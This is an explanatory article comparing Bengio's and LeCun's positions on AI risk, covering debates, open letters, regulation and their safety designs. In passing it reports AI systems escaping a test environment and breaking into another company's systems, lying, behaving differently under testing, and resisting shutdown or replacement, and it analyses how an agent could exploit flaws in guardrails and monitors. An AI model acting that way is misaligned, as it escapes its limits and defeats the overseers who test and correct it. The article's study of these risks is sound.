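During the discussion, Tegmark compared the speakers to people on a boat. Bengio warns of a waterfall ahead, Mitchell doubts that there is one, and LeCun says they will find a solution when they get closer. The comparison was slightly unfair to LeCun, who already had a design in mind, but it captures how different his position was from Mitchell's.

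The motion also set no date for the threat, and Bengio's case for preparing early didn't depend on one, but much of the debate was about how soon the threat might come and whether language models could lead to it. If today's models are a dead end, the threat may be further away, but AI research as a whole could still pose one.

At the end of the evening, Bengio said he thought he would redirect his research to safe applications, such as healthcare or the environment, or to AI safety.

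### The vote

The audience voted by phone before the opening statements, and 67% supported the motion. Griffiths also asked whether the debate might change their minds. Von Wendt reports that 92% said yes, which Griffiths called extraordinary and possibly a record.

The voting application failed during the second vote, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, but he didn't announce a winner. He said ticket holders would receive a ballot by email and suggested calling it a draw for now. Von Wendt counted the raised hands visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie.

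| | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| Early result, shown at the end of the video | 61% | 39% |
| Final result, after the email vote | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The side that gains votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a Global Nerdy blog post from the following week, gave the gain as 4%. Rounding could explain the difference, because a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% would appear as 67% to 64% but is actually 3.8 points.

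On 28 June, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the vote shows only a net change of three points. If six of the 67 supporters and three of the 33 opponents in an audience of 100 had switched sides, the result would have been 64 to 36, but nine people would have changed their minds. Each side would also have persuaded about 9% of the people who had disagreed with it, so the result doesn't show that LeCun and Mitchell were more persuasive.

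Nobody may also have changed their mind. Munk Debates did not say how many people returned the email ballot. Out of 1,000 people, 670 would have supported the motion at the start. If 35% of those supporters and 40% of the 330 opponents voted by email, the result would be 64% to 36% without anyone switching sides. People who enjoyed seeing the majority challenged might well have been slightly keener to vote.

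Von Wendt, who agreed with Bengio and called his own analysis heavily biased, suspected that Mitchell had helped LeCun by making him look moderate. One commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio, mostly because their arguments were already familiar. A change in votes partly reflects which arguments the audience hadn't heard before.

The vote can't show how likely the audience thought a catastrophe was, either. In his closing statement, Tegmark told them to support the motion if they thought there was any real chance of one, while the other side argued that a negligible risk didn't count. So two people who put the risk at 1 in 10,000 could reasonably have voted differently. The vote also doesn't separate people who feared only terrorists with AI from people who feared a machine that would stop anyone from switching it off.

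## Which open letters did each sign or oppose, and why?

In 2017 Bengio and LeCun both endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, drew up at a conference. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the supporters included sceptics of existential risk such as LeCun. One principle was that advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care and resources. The institute quoted that principle in a letter in March 2023. Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides on that letter, as they usually have since.

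| Date | Letter or bill | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Call for a six-month pause | Signed | Opposed it |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | Signed | Did not sign |
| October 2023 | Paper asking for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety | Lead author | Not an author |
| October 2023 | Mozilla's statement on safety and openness | Not among the 82 names listed first | Signed |
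| November 2023 | Letter to President Biden on open-source AI | Not known to have signed | Signed |
| 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Supported it | Opposed it |
| October 2025 | Call to prohibit superintelligence | Signed | Not known to have signed |
| October 2026 | Call for an international body to track containment failures | Signed | Not known to have signed |

### The six-month pause

Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 29 March 2023, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though other AI development could continue. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared rules to make future systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the laboratories refused, the signers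 wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

Bengio was worried about competition as well as the sudden acceleration and the threat of disinformation. He thought the commercial pressure ChatGPT created might lead companies to give up the openness of the previous decade, and that the least cautious companies could get ahead by cutting corners. He suspected many people in these companies wanted rules that would bind everyone. He also feared that powerful AI would concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries.

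Bengio had only a "slim" hope that AI companies would slow down, but he thought the pause letter was worth signing to start a public discussion. His signature therefore doesn't show that he expected a pause or thought six months would be enough.

LeCun's name appeared on the letter as well, but he hadn't signed it. Someone had also added the name of Xi Jinping, the president of China. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* attributes the false signatures to poor checking of signers' identities. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the letter's premise, as Yao reported in *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* (2023).

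### LeCun and Ng reply

LeCun gave his reasons on 7 April in an online discussion with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he said that delaying research "smacks" of a new obscurantism. He was happy for governments to regulate AI products that reach the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but he thought that regulating research would only reduce the knowledge people need to make AI safer.

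LeCun expected AI to match or surpass people in every domain sometime in the next few decades, but thought it was too early to discuss how to make it safe, a view he repeated before the Munk Debate. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he answered that a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm, but that such harm would not justify banning AI research. The letter's signers, by contrast, wanted developers to have evidence of safety before training a system.

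LeCun's distinction between research and products is hard to apply to GPT-4. He said that OpenAI was now doing product development, because it no longer revealed how its systems worked. By that description, the pause would mostly have stopped product development, which he thought governments could sometimes regulate. But he wanted the rules to apply when a product reaches the public, while the signers wanted them to apply before training starts. LeCun's rule is enough only if a system can't do serious harm before its release.

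Ng argued that six months would make little difference on a 50-year journey to AGI. That argument depends on the timeline, since six months is 1% of 50 years but 10% of five, the shortest estimate Bengio gave that summer. Ng also thought a voluntary pause was impractical while companies and countries were competing, and said a government ban would be terrible innovation policy.

Ng rejected a comparison with the 1975 conference at which biologists agreed on containment rules for recombinant DNA experiments. He said a virus can escape from a laboratory and nobody can switch it off, but he saw no realistic risk that AI would escape, and governments can order companies to shut down their servers. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that runs only on its maker's computers, but it doesn't work for an open model, because people may be running copies all over the world. LeCun and Ng both became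 prominent defenders of open models.

LeCun called Bengio a very good friend and attributed Bengio's signature partly to politics. He said Bengio disliked secret research and considered it intrinsically bad for companies to control a technology for profit. LeCun agreed about secrecy but not about profit. Bengio's post, published two days earlier, supports some of this account, but LeCun left out Bengio's main concern, which was how people might use the technology.

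The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, said in June that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). The next month he launched his own AI company, xAI. The letter was more successful by Bengio's standard, since it started a public argument about whether AI companies should slow down.

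### One sentence about extinction

At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, and his name is listed second, after Hinton's. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that LeCun had not signed, and The Decoder noted that Meta's executives had not either. LeCun wrote on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet.

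The organisers kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about other things could sign it. It gave no probability or date, and it didn't ask anyone to stop building anything. The organisers wanted to show experts how many of their colleagues also took the most severe risks seriously. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the statement but not the call for a pause.

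Someone could sign the statement whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 50%. They could also think the best way to reduce the risk is for a careful company to build the technology first. LeCun's refusal is more informative than most because he explained it. He thought the risk was negligible, so he couldn't consistently call reducing it a global priority.

### A third of the budget for safety

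In October 2023 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which later appeared in Science in revised form. They asked AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The Science version estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. If safety received a similar share of spending, the proposal would have increased that share more than tenfold.

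The demand for a fixed share of spending on safety research follows from the belief that AI could become much more capable within a few years, before anyone knew how to control it. A fixed share would make safety funding grow as fast as AI budgets, but it would not guarantee that researchers solve the problem in time, since a hard scientific problem may take years regardless of funding. The paper therefore also called for governments to be able to stop development of a system if it showed dangerous capabilities.

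LeCun was arguing with Bengio on Facebook and X that month. He could have supported more safety research without accepting the reasons given for it, since he thought engineers would make AI safe by working on it. But he thought current designs were the wrong approach, so safety work had to be part of building better AI. No leading company is known to have adopted the one-third rule.

### The letters for open models

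LeCun signed two letters that autumn, as governments began to write rules for AI. President Biden issued an executive order on 30 October that called for testing guidelines for powerful models, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park two days later.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepted that people can abuse open models, but pointed out that they can abuse closed ones too. It argued that technology becomes safer when more people can examine it, and warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. LeCun and Ng both signed it. Two researchers from Mila, Irina Rish and Blake Richards, also signed, so Bengio's own institute was divided.

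The letter to Biden followed on 3 November. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz organised it, and LeCun signed along with the games programmer John Carmack and others. According to McNamara's *Open Source AI* (2023), the letter was about the threat of restrictions on open-source AI. Many start-up founders and investors shared this concern. Press Herald reported that they suspected Google, Microsoft and OpenAI of embracing regulation to lock in their lead.

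According to a commentary for the Federalist Society, LeCun warned that a very small number of very large companies would control AI if industry leaders got the regulation they wanted. His emphasis had changed since April, when he was asked whether he worried that a few companies would own the most advanced models. He answered "No", because he expected competition to spread the technology quickly. The two positions are compatible if he thought that only regulation could stop that spread.

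Biden's order also led to a public consultation on open models, to which Creative Commons and many other groups contributed (*CC Joins Civil Society Letter Urging U.S. to Support Openness and Transparency*, 2024). In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended monitoring them for new dangers. That was close to what LeCun wanted, but many others had asked for the same thing, so his letters may have had little influence.

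### Which mistake is harder to undo?

Bengio and LeCun both feared concentrated power, but Bengio thought open models could also do irreversible harm, since a developer can't recall downloaded copies. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

LeCun could reply that concentrated power is hard to reverse as well. If a law drives open models off the market, the remaining companies will have the money and influence to defend it. Their products may also become the main way people get information. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that LeCun argued in a June 2026 speech at the United Nations that proprietary AI was too expensive and too centralised for most countries to rely on.

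A simple calculation can include both dangers. Let *p* be the probability that an open release leads to a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do. Let *B* be the ordinary benefit lost by keeping the model closed, *q* the probability that restrictions leave a few companies in control, and *C* the harm of that. Keeping the model closed is better if

*p* × *H* > *B* + *q* × *C*

Suppose *B* is 1, *C* is 100, *q* is 10% and *H* is 10,000. The right side is then 11, so keeping the model closed is better if *p* is above 0.11%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Bengio can favour restrictions even if a catastrophe is unlikely. They also show why LeCun can consistently support releasing today's models if he thinks they add almost nothing to what people can already do. Because *p* may grow as models become more capable, someone could support releasing one model openly and oppose releasing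 its successor.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. In its final form it covered new models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued developers who didn't comply.

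Bengio supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In August 2024 he, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. LeCun argued on X that governments should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. He predicted that if developers were liable for bad uses of products other people built on their models, companies would stop releasing open models, which would hurt universities and start-ups.

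The $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly every university and start-up from direct regulation, but LeCun objected that they depend on models from companies like Meta, which the bill did cover. The bill's final version eased an obvious problem for open models by limiting the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control. Liability remained a problem because a developer would still have had to consider what strangers might do with its model.

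Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, arguing that it would hinder innovation and weaken the United States' lead in technology. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it regulated large models even when people used them for harmless purposes, which was similar to LeCun's argument. He also said that smaller models could be just as dangerous, though LeCun would probably have opposed regulating those too. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

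Bengio also wanted agreement between countries. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 he and other leading scientists warned that loss of control over AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. They asked countries to set up authorities to respond to AI incidents and eventually to create an international body.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and a broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably. Bengio signed the call, saying that AI might surpass most people at most mental tasks within a few years and that scientists first had to learn how to design systems that could not harm people.

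The 2023 pause would have lasted at least six months, but the proposed prohibition on superintelligence has no set length. Lifting it would require a broad consensus, so people who now disagree would have to agree. If LeCun built his objective-driven AI and declared it safe, Bengio might not be convinced, and the prohibition would continue. A signer would want this if the danger is real, but if it isn't, people could wait indefinitely for possible benefits. By 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, and several companies were still openly trying to build superintelligence.

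### The letters of 2026

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open models, as Constantin reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Nichols (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that other large AI companies soon joined them, but Anthropic did not. Neither LeCun nor Bengio is known to have signed, although LeCun had been making the same case for years. His argument became less simple when some of the firms he had feared would shut out open models said they supported them.

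LeCun had accused Anthropic in June of lobbying to make open source illegal, French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported. Yet he took the company's side when the US government blocked foreigners from using two of its models, comparing the ban to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He had made the same comparison in 2023 to argue against the pause, saying the Ottoman Empire became an intellectual backwater after it stopped the printing press. The comparison is a good warning against suppressing knowledge, but it is a limited guide to the risks of AI because a printing press doesn't act on what it prints.

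Later in July, staff at AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause yet, only the option of one. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. One was an unreleased research system, so LeCun's 2023 proposal to regulate only products on the market would not have covered it.

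On 13 October more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI during tests and to keep a record of failures. They wanted developers to report every such failure to the body, which would eventually make it public (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Canada's AI minister had suggested a similar body two weeks earlier, so the letter did not prompt his suggestion.

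This request is closer to LeCun's thinking than most of the others Bengio has signed. LeCun has long said that AI will become safe in much the same way as aviation, which became safer partly because investigators studied accidents and shared what they learned. But Bengio wants such records because he expects later failures to be much worse.

### What can a signature show?

Signing one of these letters doesn't commit a person to everything its other supporters believe. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed both the extinction statement and Mozilla's. Someone can think both that AI might cause extinction and that openness is the best protection.

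Signers may also disagree with parts of a letter. The letter to Biden falsely claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a neural network produces a particular output. Carmack later said he hadn't proofread the letter, and he and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz both admitted the mistake. LeCun probably signed because he wanted to protect open models, and his signature is poor evidence that he thought researchers could explain how they work.

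People's actions outside the letters are often better evidence of their beliefs. According to French Tech Journal, LeCun argued vehemently in weekly debates among Meta's leaders for releasing Llama 2 as an open model, before Mark Zuckerberg agreed to it. He kept defending open models after he left Meta and the company became less open, so he wasn't just repeating his employer's position.

People who sincerely support an open letter can still be wrong about why they hold their views. In his open letter of October 2026, Bengio wrote that he had once fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and had believed what he needed to in order to keep doing the work he loved.

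## What have they said to each other directly?

In October 2023, LeCun and Bengio backed rival statements on AI policy and argued with each other on Facebook. LeCun started the argument by calling on the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up. He meant those who did not believe in extinction scenarios, or who believed that we have agency in making AI powerful, reliable and safe and that open-source platforms are the best way to do it. Because of the "or", this group could include someone who thought extinction was a real danger but trusted people to build AI safely and in the open.

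LeCun's understanding of Bengio's views had been out of date for some months. That spring he had told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, also on Facebook, that neither Bengio nor Hinton gave any significant probability to AI killing everyone. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the pause letter. LeCun's claim was a fair guess in early April, when Bengio worried mostly about misuse, but no longer by that summer.

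### Prudence, money and weapons

VentureBeat reported that LeCun's post drew more than 150 comments. In one, Bengio responded to the post point by point. He wrote that the issue was prudence, not "believing" in specific scenarios, and that neither LeCun nor anyone else had given him a credible argument that people would be safe with powerful AI that did not share their aims.

LeCun had argued since 2019 that machines would lack a drive to preserve themselves unless people built it in. Bengio also raised a problem that better engineering can't solve, which is that somebody might build in this drive deliberately, even after researchers had found a safe design. He wrote that some people seem to want humanity to welcome AI as its successor, and he named Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Someone with that view might give a machine this drive as a gift.

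Bengio agreed that people have agency, but said people were investing 50 to 100 times as much in making AI more capable as in safety and governance. LeCun answered that a lot of money was already going into making AI safe and reliable. They may have been counting different things. Companies have reason to pay to stop a chatbot from inventing facts, because that makes it more reliable and easier to sell, but this work may do little to help control a machine smarter than its makers.

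Bengio said he had supported open source all his adult life but that future systems would be more dangerous in the wrong hands. He compared LeCun's position to the libertarian view that anyone should be allowed to own a machine gun, a view he remembered LeCun rejecting. He wrote that governments don't let just anyone build nuclear bombs, handle dangerous pathogens or fly passenger jets.

LeCun replied that AI is not like a weapon, because its purpose is to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. But jets aren't meant to cause harm either, and governments still decide who may fly them. LeCun often cites jets as a technology that engineers made safe, and licensing pilots helped make them safe. The machine gun is a worse comparison than the jet because it has few peaceful uses, while restricting an AI model also takes it away from doctors and teachers.

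Jason Eisner, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, supported the comparison with weapons. Bengio replied that nobody could eliminate the risk, but that restricting access to powerful systems would reduce the harm. LeCun thought it better to design AI for safety than to imagine catastrophes. The two are hard to separate, because an engineer has to imagine a failure before designing against it.

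### "Fear-mongering"

The argument then spread to X. On 29 October, just before Britain's AI safety summit, Max Tegmark, Bengio's partner at the Munk Debate, wrote to LeCun that the arguments of Bengio, Hinton and others "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun answered that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying". In the same post, which DailyAI reproduces in part, he told Tegmark that "You, Geoff, and Yoshua" were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research.

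LeCun then warned that if "your fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. He was addressing Tegmark and had just complained about him, Hinton and Bengio, so "your" more naturally refers to the scientists than to the founders of AI companies. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* also read it that way. On this reading, LeCun accused the executives of lobbying and the scientists of spreading fears that the lobbyists could use. Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) instead treated the remark as an accusation against the founders.

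Two days later LeCun told Hinton that "You and Yoshua are inadvertently helping" those who wanted to close off AI research, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). By saying "inadvertently", he avoided accusing Bengio of bad faith. He was objecting to the effects of Bengio's warnings, which doesn't show that the warnings are false, because lobbyists can use true warnings too.

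Hinton parodied what LeCun had said at the Munk Debate about good people having more powerful AI. He posted that people should open-source nuclear weapons too, since the good guys would always have bigger ones.

LeCun also argued in his long post to Tegmark that individual people they both knew were building AI, and that these people could choose to build the right things. AI is not "some natural phenomenon beyond our control", he wrote, as quoted in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. He thought calls to regulate research implied that the people building AI were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil.

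Bengio's argument applies even if everyone involved is competent and means well. Suppose five careful companies would each like to spend a year testing a new system, but each expects at least one of the others to release early. All five may then release early. Rules that bind all five would let each company spend the year testing, as it wanted to.

That week, Bengio wrote in the Globe and Mail that the major risks of AI were "keeping me up at night", especially when he thought about his grandson. LeCun used the same phrase about the prospect of a few American and Chinese companies controlling what everyone reads and sees. VentureBeat reported that he also posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, captioned as a reminder that people can disagree about important things "but still be good friends". Bengio responded to the posts in an interview with Insider that Thursday.

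### From Montreal to Delhi

Over the next two years they took opposite sides on California's SB 1047. They also received the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with Hinton, as LeCun and Manyika mention. On 5 February 2026 both spoke at a workshop on world models at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and sat on the same panel. An attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), summarise what they said.

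On the panel, the researcher Alessandro Lazaric asked why a policy, a network that maps a situation directly to an action, would handle new situations any worse than a world model. LeCun answered that a model of how the world works is far simpler than a rule that gives the right action in every situation. Bengio agreed, and had made much the same argument about the game of Go in 2023.

They disagreed about language. LeCun called text "a crutch" because animals plan without it. Bengio said people can adopt a new way of thinking just by hearing about it. The difference affects safety because Bengio wants his system to explain what it observes in sentences people can read, whereas LeCun's world models use abstract lists of numbers. Somebody would have to translate a rule such as "do not hurt people" into those numbers.

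Later that month, Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems in controlled experiments had lied, tried to resist shutdown and behaved differently when they knew they were being tested, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He proposed building systems that understand and predict the world without goals or intentions, leaving people to decide how to use the predictions. LeCun, who also spoke at the summit, called AGI overhyped and said AI should amplify human intelligence, according to Panda's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He objected to Bengio's proposal, saying that no system is useful without an objective. Bengio answered that he was against hidden goals, not all goals.

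Part of this disagreement is about the word "objective". Every neural network has a training objective, the score that its learning algorithm improves, and Bengio's would too. He wants to avoid a system that prefers some outcomes in the world and chooses its answers to bring them about. A weather model is trained for accuracy and is useful to farmers, but it has no preference about whether it rains. LeCun's objection is therefore wrong about predictors, though it holds for a robot, which needs some objective to choose one action over another.

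Bengio's answer was consistent with his earlier statements. In January he had told Fortune that he was very confident of being able to build AI without "hidden goals, hidden agendas". *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) had already described AI without agency as a possible path towards safer agents. But when Wiblin suggested in an April 2026 interview that the idea was more compatible with agency than people had realised, Bengio agreed and said he could have communicated it better.

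### How LeCun's guardrails would work

LeCun wants people to write the objective themselves, in a separate part of the machine. His objective-driven AI uses the planning loop from his 2022 paper, which looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. LeCun (2023) described both reasoning and planning as a search for the lowest value of a quantity he calls energy. With safety constraints, which he calls guardrails, the machine solves a problem of this form:

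choose the plan with the lowest *T*(plan), among plans for which *G*(plan) = 0

*T* measures how badly a plan would do the task, and *G* measures how far its predicted results would break the guardrails. A plan that would break a guardrail is rejected, however well it would do the task.

At the Mila workshop, LeCun called such a system "safe by construction". Developers make an LLM safer mainly by training it further, and he said some prompt can always get around that training. A guardrail in his design operates while the machine is choosing what to do, so a prompt can't get around it.

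V-JEPA 2, a video model from LeCun's former group at Meta that can direct a robot arm, shows how far this has got. It predicts the results of many possible sequences of arm movements and picks the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. For longer tasks, people had to supply pictures of intermediate steps, such as the arm holding the object. The cost function measures, in effect, how different the predicted scene is from the picture, which is much easier to specify than a requirement not to hurt anyone.

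According to the notes, V-JEPA 2 captured the persistence of hidden objects well but collisions less well. A guardrail can only evaluate what the world model predicts, so if the model doesn't predict that the arm will hit someone, *G* will be zero and the plan will go ahead.

### Who writes the cost function?

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on AI alignment, raised a problem with LeCun's 2022 paper that even a perfect world model would not solve. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepted that the design might lead to a controllable and kind machine, but argued that somebody would first have to work out what to put in its "intrinsic cost" module, the fixed component that scores how bad a situation is.

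LeCun's paper had suggested hunger, pain and curiosity as possible ingredients. Byrnes objected that each gives a machine reasons to resist control. If running out of power counts as hunger, for example, the machine does better by stopping people from unplugging it. He added that curiosity may be necessary for learning, and that removing all three would not be enough anyway, because even an objective like designing a better solar cell gives a machine the same reasons to resist.

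The paper said very little about what would make the machine kind, so Byrnes worked out a version himself. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate how happy the humans in it seem. The designers train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the cost module. The robot could then get excellent scores by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also discover that the network wrongly gives high scores to videos with certain odd textures, and spend its time making those.

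These examples are deliberately extreme, but there is a general reason to expect something like them. A planner looks for whatever scores best, so if the scoring has a mistake in it, the planner is likely to find it. Imagine a hospital robot with a guardrail against touching anyone it can detect:

| Plan for delivering medicine | Time | People detected in the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go around the ward | 60 seconds | 0 | Nobody is hurt |
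| Go straight across the ward | 30 seconds | 2 | The guardrail rules it out |
| Go through a curtain | 20 seconds | 0 | The robot hits a patient behind it |

The robot chooses the curtain because that is the fastest plan its guardrail allows. Shuran Song, a robotics researcher, described a harmless real case at the Mila workshop. Her team gave a robot policy separate rewards for picking up an object, lifting it and placing it, and the policy got stuck at picking up.

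LeCun's general answer, which he also gave at the Munk Debate, is to start with weak machines and fix problems as they appear. Here, that would mean adding a rule about curtains. His point that nobody can talk the machine out of its guardrails addresses a different worry. Guardrails that users can't override protect bad rules as well as good ones, especially since the 2022 design made the cost module impossible to alter.

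Byrnes didn't think the problem was hopeless. He guessed that the equivalent part of the human brain would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code, though nobody knows what those lines are. A reply to him, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggested changes to LeCun's design that might deal with his objections. Byrnes disagreed with LeCun mostly about when the problem has to be solved. He compared the paper to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that included only a few sentences on whether the species would care about people. He thought anyone with such a plan should stop the rest of the work until they had an answer, whereas LeCun expected the answer to emerge along with the design.

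### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio wants to first build an AI that can be trusted to judge the consequences of actions, and leave choosing actions until later. He told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety", and he said this requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data.

The workshop notes explain the change to the data with the sentence "the earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on this sentence becomes a little more likely to write it. Scientist AI would instead be trained on the true statement that a particular author wrote "the earth is flat". It would then have to estimate separately the probability that the earth is flat, and look for other statements that explain why the author wrote that. This should teach it to tell what is true from what people say.

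The change to the training objective is meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. Its score would depend only on how well it explains existing data, not on what happens after someone acts on its predictions. This rules out reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions.

Bengio also proposed a way to measure whether a predictor *Q* is acting like an agent with a particular goal:

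agency score = P(goal achieved if people use *Q*) − P(goal achieved without *Q*'s predictions)

He argued that a predictor is very unlikely to get a high score by accident, because reaching a goal usually takes many coordinated steps. If a random move in Go has a 1% chance of being right, the chance of making 100 right moves in a row is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes a system that might not report everything it knows, but people could trust what it said with high confidence. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. If the system was confident that an action was safe, the action could go ahead.

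That would be enough to build a guardrail for other AI. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and software blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio suggests using it to monitor agents that people don't trust. Developers could also build a new agent around the predictor, with goals that people choose.

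### The same problem in Bengio's design

Somebody still has to say what counts as harm, just as somebody has to write LeCun's cost function. Bengio's design has an advantage here, because it can allow for doubt about what people meant. Suppose an agent running an apartment building proposes to turn the heating off at night. If "harm" means injury, the risk is 1%. If it includes making people miserable, the risk is 60%. A predictor that gives the broader meaning a 20% chance of being the intended one would put the overall risk at

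0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%

and a limit of 5% would block the plan. A cost function that considered only injuries would allow it. LeCun could write uncertainty into his cost function too, but he would then need something much like Bengio's predictor to estimate it.

Somebody must also choose the limit. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a risk just under 0.1%, it will do harm about ten times a day on average. And an agent that tries many actions until one passes may find one whose danger the predictor missed, as the hospital robot did with the curtain. Giving the predictor no goals doesn't prevent this, because the agent does the searching.

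The 10⁻²⁰⁰ figure also overstates the strength of Bengio's argument that agency won't arise by accident, because training doesn't pick networks at random. Go programs make long runs of good moves because their training rewards winning. Bengio's restrictions are supposed to remove such rewards, but training would still reward accuracy, which planning may improve. To predict a chess champion's moves, for instance, a network may have to work out good moves itself. Bengio says the system would understand agents without being one. Researchers would have to test very capable systems to find out whether training can reliably achieve that.

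Predictions can also change what they predict. If people trust the system and it gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and the bank will probably fail. If it gives a 5% chance, they stay calm and the bank probably survives. Either prediction would prove accurate. Bengio wants the system to choose between them without regard to their effects. That would stop it from steering events on purpose, but its choice would still determine what happened to the bank.

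*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different difficulty, which is that nobody can work out what causes what from correlations alone. That takes either experiments or assumptions about causes, and Bengio rules out reinforcement learning, which lets a system learn by trying things. Song's robots offer some support for this. Her world model, trained on video, missed effects of friction and force that don't show up well on camera, and learning from the results of a real robot's actions helped to correct this. Scientist AI could still read about other people's experiments or suggest new ones for people to carry out. That would probably be slower than letting a machine experiment for itself, and a company in a hurry might not want to wait.

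### What they agree on

LeCun and Bengio both want to separate a machine's knowledge of the world from its choice of actions. They also want people to set the machine's goals openly, and the machine to check the likely consequences of an action before taking it. Their designs could work together, with Scientist AI estimating the value of *G* for LeCun's planner.

They also agree that the design of current LLMs is unsafe, though for different reasons. LeCun called them "intrinsically unsafe" in 2023, and he argued at Mila that training can't guarantee what they will do when given a new prompt. Bengio objects that they pick up goals nobody chose, partly by imitating people, who want to stay alive, and partly through training that rewards them for pleasing people. According to the workshop notes, he said that about 80% of advanced reasoning models tried to preserve themselves when told they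 would be replaced.

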